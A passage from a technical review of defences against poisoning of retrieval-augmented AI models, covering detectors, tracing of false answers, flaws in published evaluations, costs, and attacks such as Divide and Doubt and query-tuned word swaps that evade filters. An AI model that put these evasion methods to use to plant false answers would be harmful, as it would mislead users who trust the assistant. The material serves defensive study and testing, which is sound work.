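H is 1.61 when five passages have equal shares, and falls to 1.23 when one has 60% and the other four have 10% each. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples of clean and poisoned contexts, combines H with related measurements. With two of five passages planted, its AUROC on three sets of questions that need several passages was 0.83–0.93 using ten answers per question and 0.80–0.88 using one. D-SCAN also detected attacks that had failed to change the answer, which could warn an operator before one succeeds.

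Kumar and Sahaym report that the planted passages in this test had 119–162 words and the clean ones had 100. Word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999, so the test can't show how much of D-SCAN's result comes from attention.

### Activations and gradients

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) examines a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another as it processes text. It records them for the last token of the prompt, after the model has read all the passages. A neural network compares the recording with 100 labelled examples and gives it the label of the nearest one, "correct" or "poisoned".

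In the main tests, with five generators and the three usual question sets, RevPRAG detected 97.0–99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1–7.0% of correct ones. It did about as well when only one of the five passages was planted, so it doesn't depend on planted passages resembling one another. But its training and test data included only successful attacks and correct answers, leaving out the less clear cases in between. When Ren and colleagues retested it, they got an AUROC of only 0.71–0.75.

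RevPRAG flags suspicious answers but doesn't identify the passage responsible, so an operator can withhold an answer but doesn't know which passage to delete. The operator also has to retrain the classifier for each generator, because activations differ between models.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method for identifying the attacker's answer before the generator writes anything. For each passage, TRACE calculates how strongly each token affects the probability that the model would continue with the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:".

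influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | passage)‖

The gradient ∇ measures how much the probability changes when the token's vector shifts slightly. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It keeps phrases that recur in at least three or four passages, depending on the setting. It then repeats the calculation with each of those phrases in place of *y* and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur.

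If four planted passages contain "two years", TRACE should produce that phrase. It recovered at least part of the attacker's answer in roughly 90% of attacks on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and in more than 70% on HotpotQA. Because TRACE relies on repetition, it can't detect a single planted passage, and it can raise a false alarm when four legitimate passages contain "five years". At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of clean contexts, but the false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three legitimate passages supported the right answer.

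The table gives the published rates for these four methods and the access each one needs.

| Method | What it flags | Attacks detected | False positives | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV Filter | a passage | 47–100% of planted passages removed | 5–45% | attention weights, from the generator or a stand-in |
| D-SCAN | the retrieved context | AUROC 0.83–0.93 | no published rate | attention weights |
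| RevPRAG | the answer | 97.0–99.9% | 0.1–7.0% | activations |
| TRACE | the retrieved context | 88% | 13% | gradients |

Commercial providers don't normally give customers any of this access. A provider could run the checks itself, or a customer could use an open model as a stand-in, as Choudhary and colleagues did. But an open model may not be misled by the same passages as the commercial one.

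### Tracing a wrong answer

When an attack gets past every filter, a user may still notice the wrong answer. Suppose the assistant tells an employee that a warranty lasts two years, and a customer then shows her a certificate for five. If she reports the error, the operator has the question and the false answer, which no filter has in advance. Software can then check whether a passage supports "two years", rather than whether it looks suspicious.

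RAGForensics, the system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), starts from a report of a false answer. It retrieves the top passages for the question, and a language model judges which of them caused that answer. RAGForensics sets those passages aside and retrieves again, until it finds no hostile passage among the top results. It repeats the search because an attacker may plant more passages than one retrieval returns. If an attacker plants twelve and the system retrieves five at a time, deleting the first five only moves the next five up.

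Searching this way takes much less computation than checking the whole corpus, and fewer honest passages risk being misjudged. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt RAGForensics with three small open models, it detected 85–99% of PoisonedRAG attacks. TRACE could complement RAGForensics by supplying a suspected false answer before any user complains.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents RAGOrigin, which also starts from a user's report of the question and the wrong answer. RAGOrigin was tested on 15 attacks, but Kumar and Sahaym found the exact target question in all 500 planted texts they checked and in none of 9,500 clean ones. A simple text search for the question would have separated the two groups, so high accuracy on these texts is weak evidence that RAGOrigin can find planted passages that don't repeat the question.

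Tracing lets an operator repair the corpus instead of blocking one answer. Once the pump company knows which passage was responsible, it can delete the document, check what else the same account or website supplied, and look for notes the assistant saved from that document. These steps all require the index to record where each passage came from.

It also depends on someone noticing the error. Most employees who ask the assistant about the warranty don't know the answer, so they may never find out that the one they got was wrong. Reports can also be mistaken or malicious. If someone reports the true answer, "five years", as an error, the software will trace it to the manufacturer's terms. The company should therefore have a person check the passages before deleting them.

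### Questions that need several passages

Suppose an employee asks whether the pump at the Lyon plant is still under warranty. A purchase record shows that Lyon bought a P40 in March 2022, and the manufacturer's warranty terms cover the P40 for five years. The generator needs both documents to answer, but under RobustRAG it processes them separately. It outputs "I don't know" for each, so there are no answers to count in the vote.

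RobustRAG can group neighbouring passages and produce one answer per group, but this helps only if the retriever ranks the two documents next to each other. Larger groups also weaken the certificate. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, so a single planted passage corrupts one vote in four instead of one in ten.

When a question needs two documents, PRA-RAG may leave one out as it picks three passages from eight. A random choice would include both in only six of the 56 possible subsets. The leave-one-out test removes only one passage at a time, but removing either document changes the answer, so both look suspicious. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their signals are weaker on such questions.

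The accuracy losses on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, are smaller than this reasoning suggests. In Tan and colleagues' tests without an attack, Mistral and Vicuna each answered 55% of questions correctly with no defence. With RobustRAG they scored 57% and 44% respectively, and with PRA-RAG 49% and 50%. As with TrustRAG, the models' memory of public facts probably helped.

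Attention filters suit these questions better, because the generator reads all the passages together. On HotpotQA, the AV Filter let fewer attacks succeed than RobustRAG's keyword vote in every setting Choudhary and colleagues tried. The filter could still remove the purchase record if that document drew most of the attention.

RobustRAG fails on the Lyon question because it reads passages separately, but for the same reason it should block InceptionRAG's split claims.

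Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and holding a vote on each. The assistant would first ask which pump Lyon bought and when, then how long that pump's warranty lasts. But only one purchase record answers the first question, so a single forged record would be enough to tie the vote.

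## Whether the defences hold against better tests and attackers

Most of the detection rates in the last three sections come from the designers of the defences, who also chose the attacks, the questions and the number of hostile passages. Outside tests have found weaker protection. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defences against 13 attacks, using five public question sets and ten enlarged versions of them. The researchers concluded that detecting hostile passages had "negligible impact" on most attacks. Changing the prompt or the retrieval step helped against attacks that cause refusals but did little against false answers. Combining such changes with a filter worked best but still gave only partial protection.

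Two studies from autumn 2026 help explain why the designers' own results look so much better. Kumar and Sahaym showed that the hostile passages in many tests are easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to their false claims. Chen and colleagues built an attack, Divide and Doubt, to get past filters that compare passages. They also tested eight defences in a setting where the retrieved context often contained no honest passage.

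### Two clues in the test data

Kumar and Sahaym ran ten defences on the same retrieved passages. Seven were rebuilt versions of published filters, and three were their own filter at different thresholds. They used the four corpora described earlier (general text from Natural Questions, and medical, financial and legal text). For each corpus, they wrote or borrowed hostile passages for 100 questions, kept 40 of those for the evaluation, and retrieved ten passages per question.

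Before running any defence, they calculated two numbers for each set of hostile passages:

containment = share of hostile passages that contain the exact target question

length overlap = share of hostile passages whose word count is normal for the corpus

"Normal" means between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the honest passages. If containment is 1, a plain text search for the question finds every hostile passage. If length overlap is 0, every hostile passage could be found by counting words.

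Containment was 1.00 in all four corpora, because PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question in front of every text it plants. Length overlap was 1.00 for the general corpus and 0.91 for the financial one, but zero for the other two. The zero for the legal corpus is partly because Kumar and Sahaym cut the contracts into pieces of exactly 150 words, so a passage of any other length stands out.

They then built two deliberately simple detectors. On the medical corpus, a detector that only counts words caught every PoisonedRAG passage and removed no legitimate ones. On the general corpus, a detector that only searches for the question caught every PoisonedRAG passage and removed 2.5% of legitimate ones. RAGuard, which compares the two halves of each passage, did worse on both counts. A near-perfect result on such data is therefore no evidence that a filter does anything more sophisticated than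 counting words or searching for the question.

### Removing the copied question

For their main test, Kumar and Sahaym took the general-corpus passages published with PoisonedRAG and deleted only the question from the front of each. The retriever still returned 93% of them, although it would probably return fewer from a corpus of millions. RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

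| Filter | With the question: missed / honest removed | Without it: missed / honest removed |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the question | 0% / 2.5% | 88.2% / 2.3% |
| Perplexity | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 76.3% / 6.1% |
| DRS | 85.4% / 15.4% | 93.0% / 16.4% |
| Near-duplicate filter | 67.8% / 0.5% | 98.9% / 0.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% / 14.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | 17.2% / 11.7% |
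| Contradiction filter | 93.5% / 45.8% | 86.6% / 38.8% |

TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better because they look for passages that resemble one another, and five texts written to support the same false answer remain similar even without the copied question. Kumar and Sahaym got much the same result with the designers' released code for both defences. TrustRAG's filter removed 99.6% of the hostile passages with the question and 98.0% without it, while RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%. But this similarity is also a feature of one attack, and an attacker can drop it as easily as the copied question.

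### Good ranking with a useless threshold

The medical test shows how a filter can fail even when it still ranks hostile passages above honest ones. The hostile medical passages were about 42 words long, far shorter than the honest ones. Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length, either with ordinary sentences from honest documents or with the same sentences after shuffling their words, which kept the length and vocabulary but removed the meaning. The table gives the share of hostile passages each filter missed.

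| Filter | Original passages | Padded with honest sentences | Padded with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 51.9% | 0% |
| RAGDefender | 0% | 40.5% | 15.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's filter | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

The shuffled version is a control for length. The perplexity filter and RAGuard missed many passages padded with fluent sentences but none padded with shuffled words, so they failed because the fluent text lowered the average perplexity, not because the passages were longer. Kumar and Sahaym had used the perplexity filter's failure as a headline result in an earlier draft, and withdrew it after this check. TrustRAG failed with both kinds of padding, probably because padding the five hostile passages differently made them less alike.

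Their own filter is a small neural network that estimates the probability that a passage is hostile. It was trained on examples in which hostile passages were short, so it gave longer passages lower probabilities. The padded hostile passages still mostly scored higher than the legitimate ones, but hardly any reached the threshold of 0.5. In the test with shuffled words, the AUROC was 0.953, yet 94% of the planted passages reached the generator's context, up from none.

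With a lower threshold, one that removed 5% of honest passages, the filter would have missed 32.1% of the hostile ones instead of 98.6%. But the operator would need to know, without warning from the attacker, that the scores had shifted. Kumar and Sahaym tried setting the threshold from a fresh sample of honest passages, which an operator could do in practice. With the fluent padding, this lowered the miss rate only from 98.3% to 75.0%, and it removed about 1.5% more of the honest passages.

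Retraining the filter without document length as an input worked much better, cutting its miss rate on the shuffled version from 98.8% to 2.6%. A set of decision trees given all the original inputs, including length, caught every padded passage. The collapse was therefore specific to how this network used length, and other detectors may not share it.

No threshold can help when the filter's scores don't separate malicious passages from genuine ones. With the question removed and the length matched, the filter's AUROC on medical text was 0.503, about the same as guessing. However, the retriever returned only 18% of these edited passages. A more effective version of the attack started from a real passage, changed only the fact in question, and adjusted the length. The retriever returned 95.8% of these medical passages, and the filter missed every one that was returned. This attack is similar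 to changing "five years" to "two years" on the supplier's page.

Testing only one of the two clues, the question or the length, can be misleading. On financial text, removing the question raised the miss rate of Kumar and Sahaym's filter by 42 points, while matching the length raised it by about one. On medical text, removing the question raised the miss rate by about one point, and matching the length raised it by 98.

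### How common these problems are

Kumar and Sahaym checked the hostile passages in 21 published evaluations, including the 2025 benchmark. Eight used passages that contained the target question. Five used passages with a different giveaway, either an unusual length or a fragment repeated two to ten times. Two used passages constructed in other ways, without the question. The publications gave too little detail to classify the remaining six.

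Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used, and only one gave a ranking measure such as AUROC. Three tried removing the question but reported only how often the attack succeeded, not how many honest passages the filter removed.

The study used only one retriever and no reranker, and its corpora are small next to the millions of passages in most poisoning research. The hostile text came from templates in 15 of the 16 combinations of corpus and attack, and the study ran five of the seven published filters only as rebuilt versions. The two clues indicated which corpora would be too easy for detectors in general, but they pointed in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 individual combinations of corpus, attack and defence. Kumar and Sahaym say that four corpora are too few to validate the method.

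### An attacker who can test the filter

In the tests so far, attackers don't adapt their passages to the filter. Kumar and Sahaym also simulated an attacker who swaps words in a passage and queries the filter to see whether it lets the passage through. With up to 500 queries per document, this attacker raised the miss rate of Kumar and Sahaym's own filter on the general corpus from 3.0% to 97.7%. The retriever no longer returned some of the altered passages, so 85% of the documents reached the generator.

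They then tested the finished passages against the other filters. RAGuard's miss rate rose from 16.2% to 89.7% and RAGDefender's from zero to 36.8%. TrustRAG's first stage missed only 6.9%, but it removed 48.7% of the legitimate passages. The attacker had tuned the passages to evade a different filter, so passages tuned to each of these filters would probably evade it more often.

The word swaps may not explain all of the rise in RAGuard's miss rate. Kumar and Sahaym say the starting passages lack the copied question, but RAGuard's miss rate on them is 16.2%, which is close to its 19.1% on passages with the question and far from its 76.3% on passages without it.

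Other defences show the same pattern. *Protection Is Not One Event* concludes that moving from fixed attacks to adaptive ones "routinely overturns the apparent success of a defense". It cites a guardrail that caught every attack in a non-adaptive test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless inputs. In separate tests, document detectors missed up to about 96% of hostile documents from adaptive attackers who knew the models' parameters.

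### Hostile passages that don't look alike

Divide and Doubt doesn't need to query the defence. Filters that compare passages generally rely on hostile passages resembling one another, so the attacker plants passages that support the same false answer in different styles and with different arguments. One passage also questions the kind of evidence that would support the true answer, which can lead the generator to discount any honest passage it receives.

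Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with the full corpora and three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. They planted five passages per question and retrieved five. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the false claim and left out the true one. For comparison, they ran PoisonedRAG with the same questions, false answers and writing model.

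The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three models, for an attacker without access to the retriever. InstructRAG has the generator reason about which passages to trust, and AstuteRAG has it compare the passages with what it learned in training. Neither defence filters passages by similarity.

| Defence | HotpotQA: PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA: Divide and Doubt | Natural Questions: PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions: Divide and Doubt |
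|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% | 4% | 18% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% | 4% | 19% |
| RAGuard | 6% | 64% | 58% | 81% |
| AstuteRAG | 48% | 63% | 32% | 38% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 68% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| InstructRAG | 79% | 81% | 76% | 84% |
| RAGDefender | 92% | 91% | 82% | 83% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% | 92% | 91% |

The new attack raised the success rate against TrustRAG on HotpotQA from 2.33% to 29.00%, and to 36.33% when the attacker knew the retriever's parameters. TrustRAG still stopped most of the attacks. Without a defence, the new attack was no stronger than PoisonedRAG, so its advantage comes from getting past the filters. The average similarity among a question's five passages on HotpotQA fell from 0.90 to 0.71, measured with the retriever's own embedding model.

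Another experiment with one of the models supports this explanation. When Chen and colleagues stopped limiting how much wording the passages had in common, the proportion that survived the clustering filter fell from 90.5% to 42.9%. Attack success against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG fell from 43.6% to 26.5%, but hardly changed when there was no defence.

### When no honest passage is left

The results for RobustRAG, RAGDefender and ReliabilityRAG are more surprising, because these defences also did badly against the older attack, although their designers had reported much better protection. Xiang and colleagues found that attacks on RobustRAG succeeded at most 15% of the time, and Kim and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded 8% of the time against RAGDefender with five planted passages.

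The number of benign passages in the context explains much of the difference. On HotpotQA, the retriever returned 98.4% of the Divide and Doubt passages, so an average of 4.9 of the five passages in the context were malicious. Kumar and Sahaym found a similar pattern with PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, where all five retrieved passages were malicious for 86 of 100 questions.

Suppose all five passages retrieved about the P40 pump are hostile and falsely say that its warranty lasts two years. RobustRAG counts five votes for two years. ReliabilityRAG finds no contradictions and keeps all five passages. RAGDefender always leaves at least one passage, so it keeps a hostile one. No way of choosing among these passages could produce the right answer, because none of them contains it.

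TrustRAG can do better because it may remove all five passages and let the model answer from memory. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the released version of TrustRAG's first stage on PoisonedRAG's top five results, it removed every passage for 84 of 100 questions. This would leave the system unable to answer a question about the P40's warranty, because the model needs the documents for that.

In testing their defences, Xiang and colleagues planted one hostile passage among ten, and Kim and colleagues always included a passage with the right answer. Chen and colleagues tested different mixtures of passages, so all three sets of results can be correct.

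The next table compares three studies of PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA. Zhurekbay and colleagues planted one passage and retrieved five. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of the split-claim attack InceptionRAG, planted two and retrieved ten. A dash means the study didn't test the defence.

| Planted and retrieved | Generator | No defence | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | RAGDefender | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
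| 1 and 5, Zhurekbay and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 73% | 70% | 39% | – | – |
| 2 and 10, Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | – | – | 13% | 65% |
| 5 and 5, Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 89% | 2% | 72% | 87% | 91% |

The ranking of TrustRAG and RobustRAG reverses between the first row and the last. RobustRAG's vote works only if honest passages outnumber hostile ones, while TrustRAG's filter needs several hostile passages to form a group. A test with only one mix of honest and hostile passages would make one defence look strong and the other nearly useless.

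Detectors outside this table also depend on the mix of hostile and clean passages. *Prevented is Not Protected* describes one that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It intercepted 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when one of the five passages was hostile, and none when all five were.

Defences can fail even when most retrieved passages are genuine. With two planted passages among ten, the InceptionRAG attack succeeded on Natural Questions 88% of the time without a defence, 72% with the AV Filter, 57% with ReliabilityRAG and 29% with RAGDefender. Zhang and colleagues also lowered its success rate by taking a majority vote among answers from separate passages, much as RobustRAG does, but accuracy on HotpotQA dropped markedly.

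Adding texts that contain the right answers to the corpus can make attacks less successful, as the 2025 benchmark showed. In the medium-sized expansion of Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and that of CorruptRAG's rewritten version, which presents the truth as outdated, fell from 88% to 50%. A company could get some of this benefit by indexing several independent documents on important subjects, but the P40's warranty may have only one authoritative source.

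### An answer that mentions the falsehood

Studies disagree partly because they count successful attacks differently. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG, with one planted passage, succeeded on 47% of Natural Questions queries when TrustRAG protected an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhou and colleagues, who designed TrustRAG, had reported 9% with a Llama model of the same size. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted every answer that contained the false phrase as a success, including answers that rejected the claim.

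*Prevented is Not Protected* scored the same answers twice, first by searching for the false phrase and then by asking GPT-4o-mini whether the answer endorsed it. The tests used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with one planted passage and five retrieved.

| Question set and defence | Answers containing the false phrase | Answers endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, none | 60% | 35% |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60% | 11% |
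| Natural Questions, RobustRAG's keyword vote | 42% | 20% |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 46% | 7% |

TrustRAG had no effect on HotpotQA and was worse than the keyword vote on Natural Questions by the first measure, but it was the better defence by the second. The 46% and 7% on Natural Questions are close to the two conflicting results for TrustRAG, so the scoring rule may explain much of that conflict.

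Differences in how studies measure attack success don't fully explain why their results differ. Two studies tested a version of RobustRAG on Natural Questions and searched the answers for the false phrase, yet one found it in 42% of answers and the other in 17%. The studies used different releases of the Llama model and different adaptations of the defence.

The total on HotpotQA stayed at 60% because TrustRAG removed the false phrase from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. The researchers read all 40 and confirmed 16 of the improvements but only six of the new errors. In the other 14 answers that gained the phrase, the model mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

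A simple instruction to be wary of unreliable evidence raised the share of answers endorsing the false claim from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Zhurekbay and colleagues had better results with InstructRAG, another defence based on prompting, but those results varied greatly by model. On Natural Questions, InstructRAG cut DenialRAG's success rate from 69% to 19% with GPT-5.2, but only from 89% to 86% with Mistral-7B.

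### What a fair test has to report

To test a defence fairly, researchers first have to describe the hostile passages as they enter the corpus. This is easy to get wrong with PoisonedRAG, because its published files contain only the persuasive text and its code adds the question later. As a result, two teams that both report testing PoisonedRAG may have used different passages. Kumar and Sahaym recommend publishing the containment and length figures, then repeating the test with each clue removed. When researchers edit a passage, they also need to check that its false claim is intact and that the retriever still returns it, because a passage that never reaches the generator hasn't evaded the defence.

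Researchers should report each filter's miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold an operator would use, and compare filters at the same false-positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym call a filter that misses nothing but removes more than half of the honest passages "a closed door, not a detector". Researchers also need enough honest passages to set the threshold. With 200, a threshold meant to remove 1% of honest passages depends on the second-highest score, so one odd document could move it a long way.

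An evaluation of a defence should report how many hostile passages the researchers planted, how many of them reached the context, and how many honest passages in the context supported the right answer. It should test the defence both on a single hostile passage among several honest ones and on an entirely hostile context, since a defence can succeed at one and fail at the other.

The four matched answers proposed in *Prevented is Not Protected* come from running each question with and without hostile passages, and with and without the defence. Researchers can then calculate

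net reduction = share of attacks prevented − share of new errors introduced

for the attacked questions, and use the other two answers to find out what the defence does when nobody is attacking. The scoring should separate answers that endorse a false claim from those that merely mention it, and people should check a sample of the automatic judgements.

The attacker in the test should know which defence is in use and be able to adapt to it. Defences that fall back on the model's memory do better on questions about public facts, so the pump company would learn more from 100 questions about its own contracts and manuals. With only 100 questions, a measured success rate of 29% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and a difference of two or three points between defences would mean very little.

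## What the defences cost

A defence adds delay and expense to every question. It also removes some legitimate passages by mistake, which is often a bigger drawback than the extra computing.

### A cost model

The cost of answering one question is roughly

cost = R × (price per token read) + W × (price per token written) + S + I/Q

R and W are the numbers of tokens that the generator reads and writes over all its passes. S is the cost of running smaller models, such as an embedding model. I is the cost of work done once per document, such as scanning it before indexing, and Q is the number of questions that share this cost.

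Suppose the retriever returns five passages of 200 tokens each for a 50-token question. Leaving aside the operator's instructions, the model reads 5 × 200 + 50 = 1,050 tokens in a normal pass. The leave-one-out test adds five passes, each with four passages and the question, or 850 tokens. The total is 1,050 + 5 × 850 = 5,300 tokens. The final answer doesn't need another pass, because the system has already generated an answer without the discarded passage.

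The table's figures for other defences are based on the same reasoning, with 200-token answers and filters that remove nothing. The last column gives the cost of the generator only, at GPT-6 Sol prices ($2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written).

| Defence | Generator passes | Tokens read | Tokens written | Other work | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,050 | 200 | none | 0.41 |
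| Perplexity filter | 1 | 1,050 | 200 | GPT-2 reads 1,000 tokens | 0.41 |
| RAGDefender | 1 | 1,050 | 200 | embeds and compares five passages | 0.41 |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 3 | 1,480 | 465 | embeds and compares five passages | 0.76 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 6 | 1,320 | 1,200 | counts keywords | 1.46 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 6 | 2,300 | 1,200 | compares ten pairs of answers | 1.66 |
| Leave-one-out test | 6 | 5,300 | 1,200 | compares five pairs of answers | 2.26 |

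The TrustRAG row is based on an allowance of 65 tokens for the text written from memory and 200 for the merged text. The RobustRAG row is based on an allowance of 20 tokens for keywords. The ReliabilityRAG row follows Gao and colleagues' description, in which the generator first answers from each passage separately and software then looks for contradictions among the answers.

The number of passes alone is a poor guide to cost. RobustRAG and the leave-one-out test both need six passes, but RobustRAG processes each passage only once, so most of its extra cost comes from generating output. If answers were only 20 tokens long, RobustRAG would cost 1.7 times as much as an undefended system, and the leave-one-out test 5.1 times as much.

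Kumar and colleagues, who designed the leave-one-out test, describe its cost as growing linearly with the number of passages. That is true of passes but not of tokens. With *k* passages of length L and a question of length *q*, the test reads

k² × L + (k + 1) × q

tokens. Going from five passages to ten raises this from 5,300 to 20,550, while a normal pass goes from 1,050 to 2,050. Repeating the test to catch a second planted passage raises the maximum number of passes from six to ten when there are five passages, and a third round raises it to 13.

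An operator running the model on its own hardware can process the leave-one-out passes as one batch. According to Kumar and colleagues, the batch takes about as long as two normal passes, though the number of tokens stays the same.

Computation outside the generator can also grow quickly with the number of passages. Checking every pair of passages for contradictions takes 10 checks for five passages and 45 for ten. PRA-RAG chooses a typical subset of three passages by comparing the possible subsets with each other. Retrieving eight passages gives 56 subsets and about 1,500 pairs of subsets to compare, while retrieving 20 gives 1,140 subsets and about 650,000 pairs. Each comparison is simple arithmetic on vectors, and Tan and colleagues suggest comparing only a random sample of subsets when there are many.

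### Measured delays

Kumar and Sahaym timed their filters on a desktop processor (AMD Ryzen 7 5700G) without a graphics card. Each filter examined the same ten candidate passages per query. The table also gives the share of legitimate passages that each filter actually removed, averaged over the four corpora in the PoisonedRAG tests, and the share it was set to remove, where its design specifies one.

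| Filter | Delay per query | Honest passages removed: intended | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRS | 0.4 ms | 1% | 10.3% |
| Near-duplicate filter | 0.4 ms | – | 3.9% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's filter, threshold 0.5 | 6 ms | – | 2.1% |
| RAGDefender | 19 ms | – | 5.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 125 ms | – | 24.4% |
| RAGuard (perplexity) | 487 ms | 10% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 503 ms | 1% | 0.3% |
| Contradiction filter | 7,258 ms | – | 42.0% |

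DRS is fast because it works on vectors, while RAGuard and the perplexity filter run GPT-2 on every passage. The contradiction filter runs a model on pairs of passages, which takes about 160 milliseconds per pair, assuming it checks each of the 45 pairs once. It was the slowest filter and also removed more legitimate text than any other.

Four other studies timed defences on graphics cards.

| Study | Hardware | Results |
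|---|---|---|
| Apurba and colleagues | one Tesla T4 | defence 5 ms, whole query 1,912 ms |
| Kim and colleagues | Intel i9-10900X processor, Quadro RTX 8000 | RAGDefender 0.77 s, RobustRAG 9.55 s |
| Jiao and colleagues | two RTX 4090s | InstructRAG 1.6 s, GuardRAG 7.7 s, ReliabilityRAG 11.3 s, RobustRAG 12.0 s |
| Gao and colleagues | four A6000s | BiRD 3.0–8.5 s, InstructRAG 3.9–6.2 s, RobustRAG 7.8–48.5 s, ReliabilityRAG 8.9–59.9 s |

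Apurba and colleagues give the clearest breakdown of response time. In their intrusion-detection system, embedding the query took 35 milliseconds, retrieval 5, the defence 5 and the generator 1,866. The generator's average time varied by about 135 milliseconds between runs, so the defence's 5 milliseconds would be unnoticeable.

### Why the figures don't form a ranking

RobustRAG took between 2.3 seconds (with Gemini, in tests by Kim and colleagues) and 48.5 seconds (with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, in tests by Gao and colleagues). RAGDefender took 19 milliseconds in one study and 774 in another, partly because the slower version used a much larger embedding model. These differences between tests of the same defence are larger than most differences between defences.

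Studies also time different steps. Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender takes between 0.76 and 0.78 seconds with all six generators, while RobustRAG's time varies tenfold. They probably timed only the filter for RAGDefender but the generator's work for RobustRAG, which would make the twelvefold advantage they report for RAGDefender too large. They also report that RobustRAG needs 15–34 gigabytes of graphics memory and RAGDefender needs none, but the generator occupies that memory anyway if the operator runs it locally.

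GuardRAG's running time of 7.7 seconds is hard to explain, because it makes no extra generator calls and used only 408 tokens per query. InstructRAG used 1,466 tokens and took 1.6 seconds. If both used the same generator, GuardRAG must have spent most of its time on something other than writing the answer, such as embedding or retrieval. Jiao and colleagues don't report a time for an undefended system, so the delay the filter adds is unknown.

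Their token counts also need careful interpretation. RobustRAG used 1,476 tokens and ReliabilityRAG 1,979, the same order as in the cost model. GuardRAG's count is low partly because it deletes passages before the generator reads them, and deleting useful passages would lower the count too.

Gao and colleagues say that BiRD adds 0.9 seconds on average, but they too don't report the times without the defence. Five of BiRD's 27 timings are exactly 3.00 seconds, and 15 of the others exceed 3.00 seconds by an exact multiple of 0.61. This pattern is unusual for measured times, so the 0.9 seconds may be only a rough estimate.

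The dollar costs are also hard to compare. Kim and colleagues report that RobustRAG cost between $1.22 and $59.00, depending on the generator, and that RAGDefender cost less than a cent. Their table labels these as costs per run, but the text mentions 100 runs. Even spread over 100 questions, $59 would be 59 cents per question, which is too much for the roughly 1,500 tokens per question that RobustRAG used in Jiao and colleagues' test. The figures would make sense if they covered 100 questions repeated 100 times, which would put RobustRAG with GPT-4o at about 0.6 cents per question.

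An operator can avoid these problems by running the same questions on its own system with and without a defence. The relevant measure is how much delay and how many tokens the defence adds. The slowest few percent of queries are worth examining separately, because an average can hide them.

### Honest passages lost

If a filter wrongly removes 5% of legitimate passages and its errors are independent, a query that retrieves ten legitimate passages has about a 40% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That chance is about 10% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 65% at a rate of 10%.

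The harm from the filter depends on how many passages contain the answer. If only the manufacturer's terms give the P40 pump's warranty, the filter removes the answer 5% of the time. At 1,000 such questions a day, about 50 would get no answer or a worse one. If three passages contain the answer, the filter removes all of them for only about one query in 8,000.

A filter that removes passages in groups concentrates its mistakes in fewer queries. When Jiao and colleagues ran GuardRAG without an attack, it removed 11.4% of legitimate passages, an average of 1.14 of the ten retrieved for each query. About 0.34 of these were near-duplicates, whose loss does little harm. The other 0.80 came from groups of three or more, so at most 27% of queries can have lost a group. Those queries may lose every passage that supports the right answer.

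Lost evidence can outweigh the benefit of a defence when attacks are rare. In Gao and colleagues' tests with PoisonedRAG, BiRD raised the accuracy of answers under attack by an average of about 30 percentage points and lowered it by 11 when there was no attack. If *a* is the share of queries under attack, the gain exceeds the loss when

30 × a > 11 × (1 − a)

which requires *a* to be above roughly 27%. Few operators face attacks on a quarter of their queries. This calculation treats all wrong answers as equally bad, however, and a false answer chosen by an attacker may do far more harm than a missing one.

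### A threshold based on harm

An operator can take that difference into account when setting a filter's threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a passage is hostile. Letting the passage through has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. If *r* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, removal is cheaper when

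p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + r)

If both mistakes cost the same, *r* is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A costlier miss lowers the threshold.

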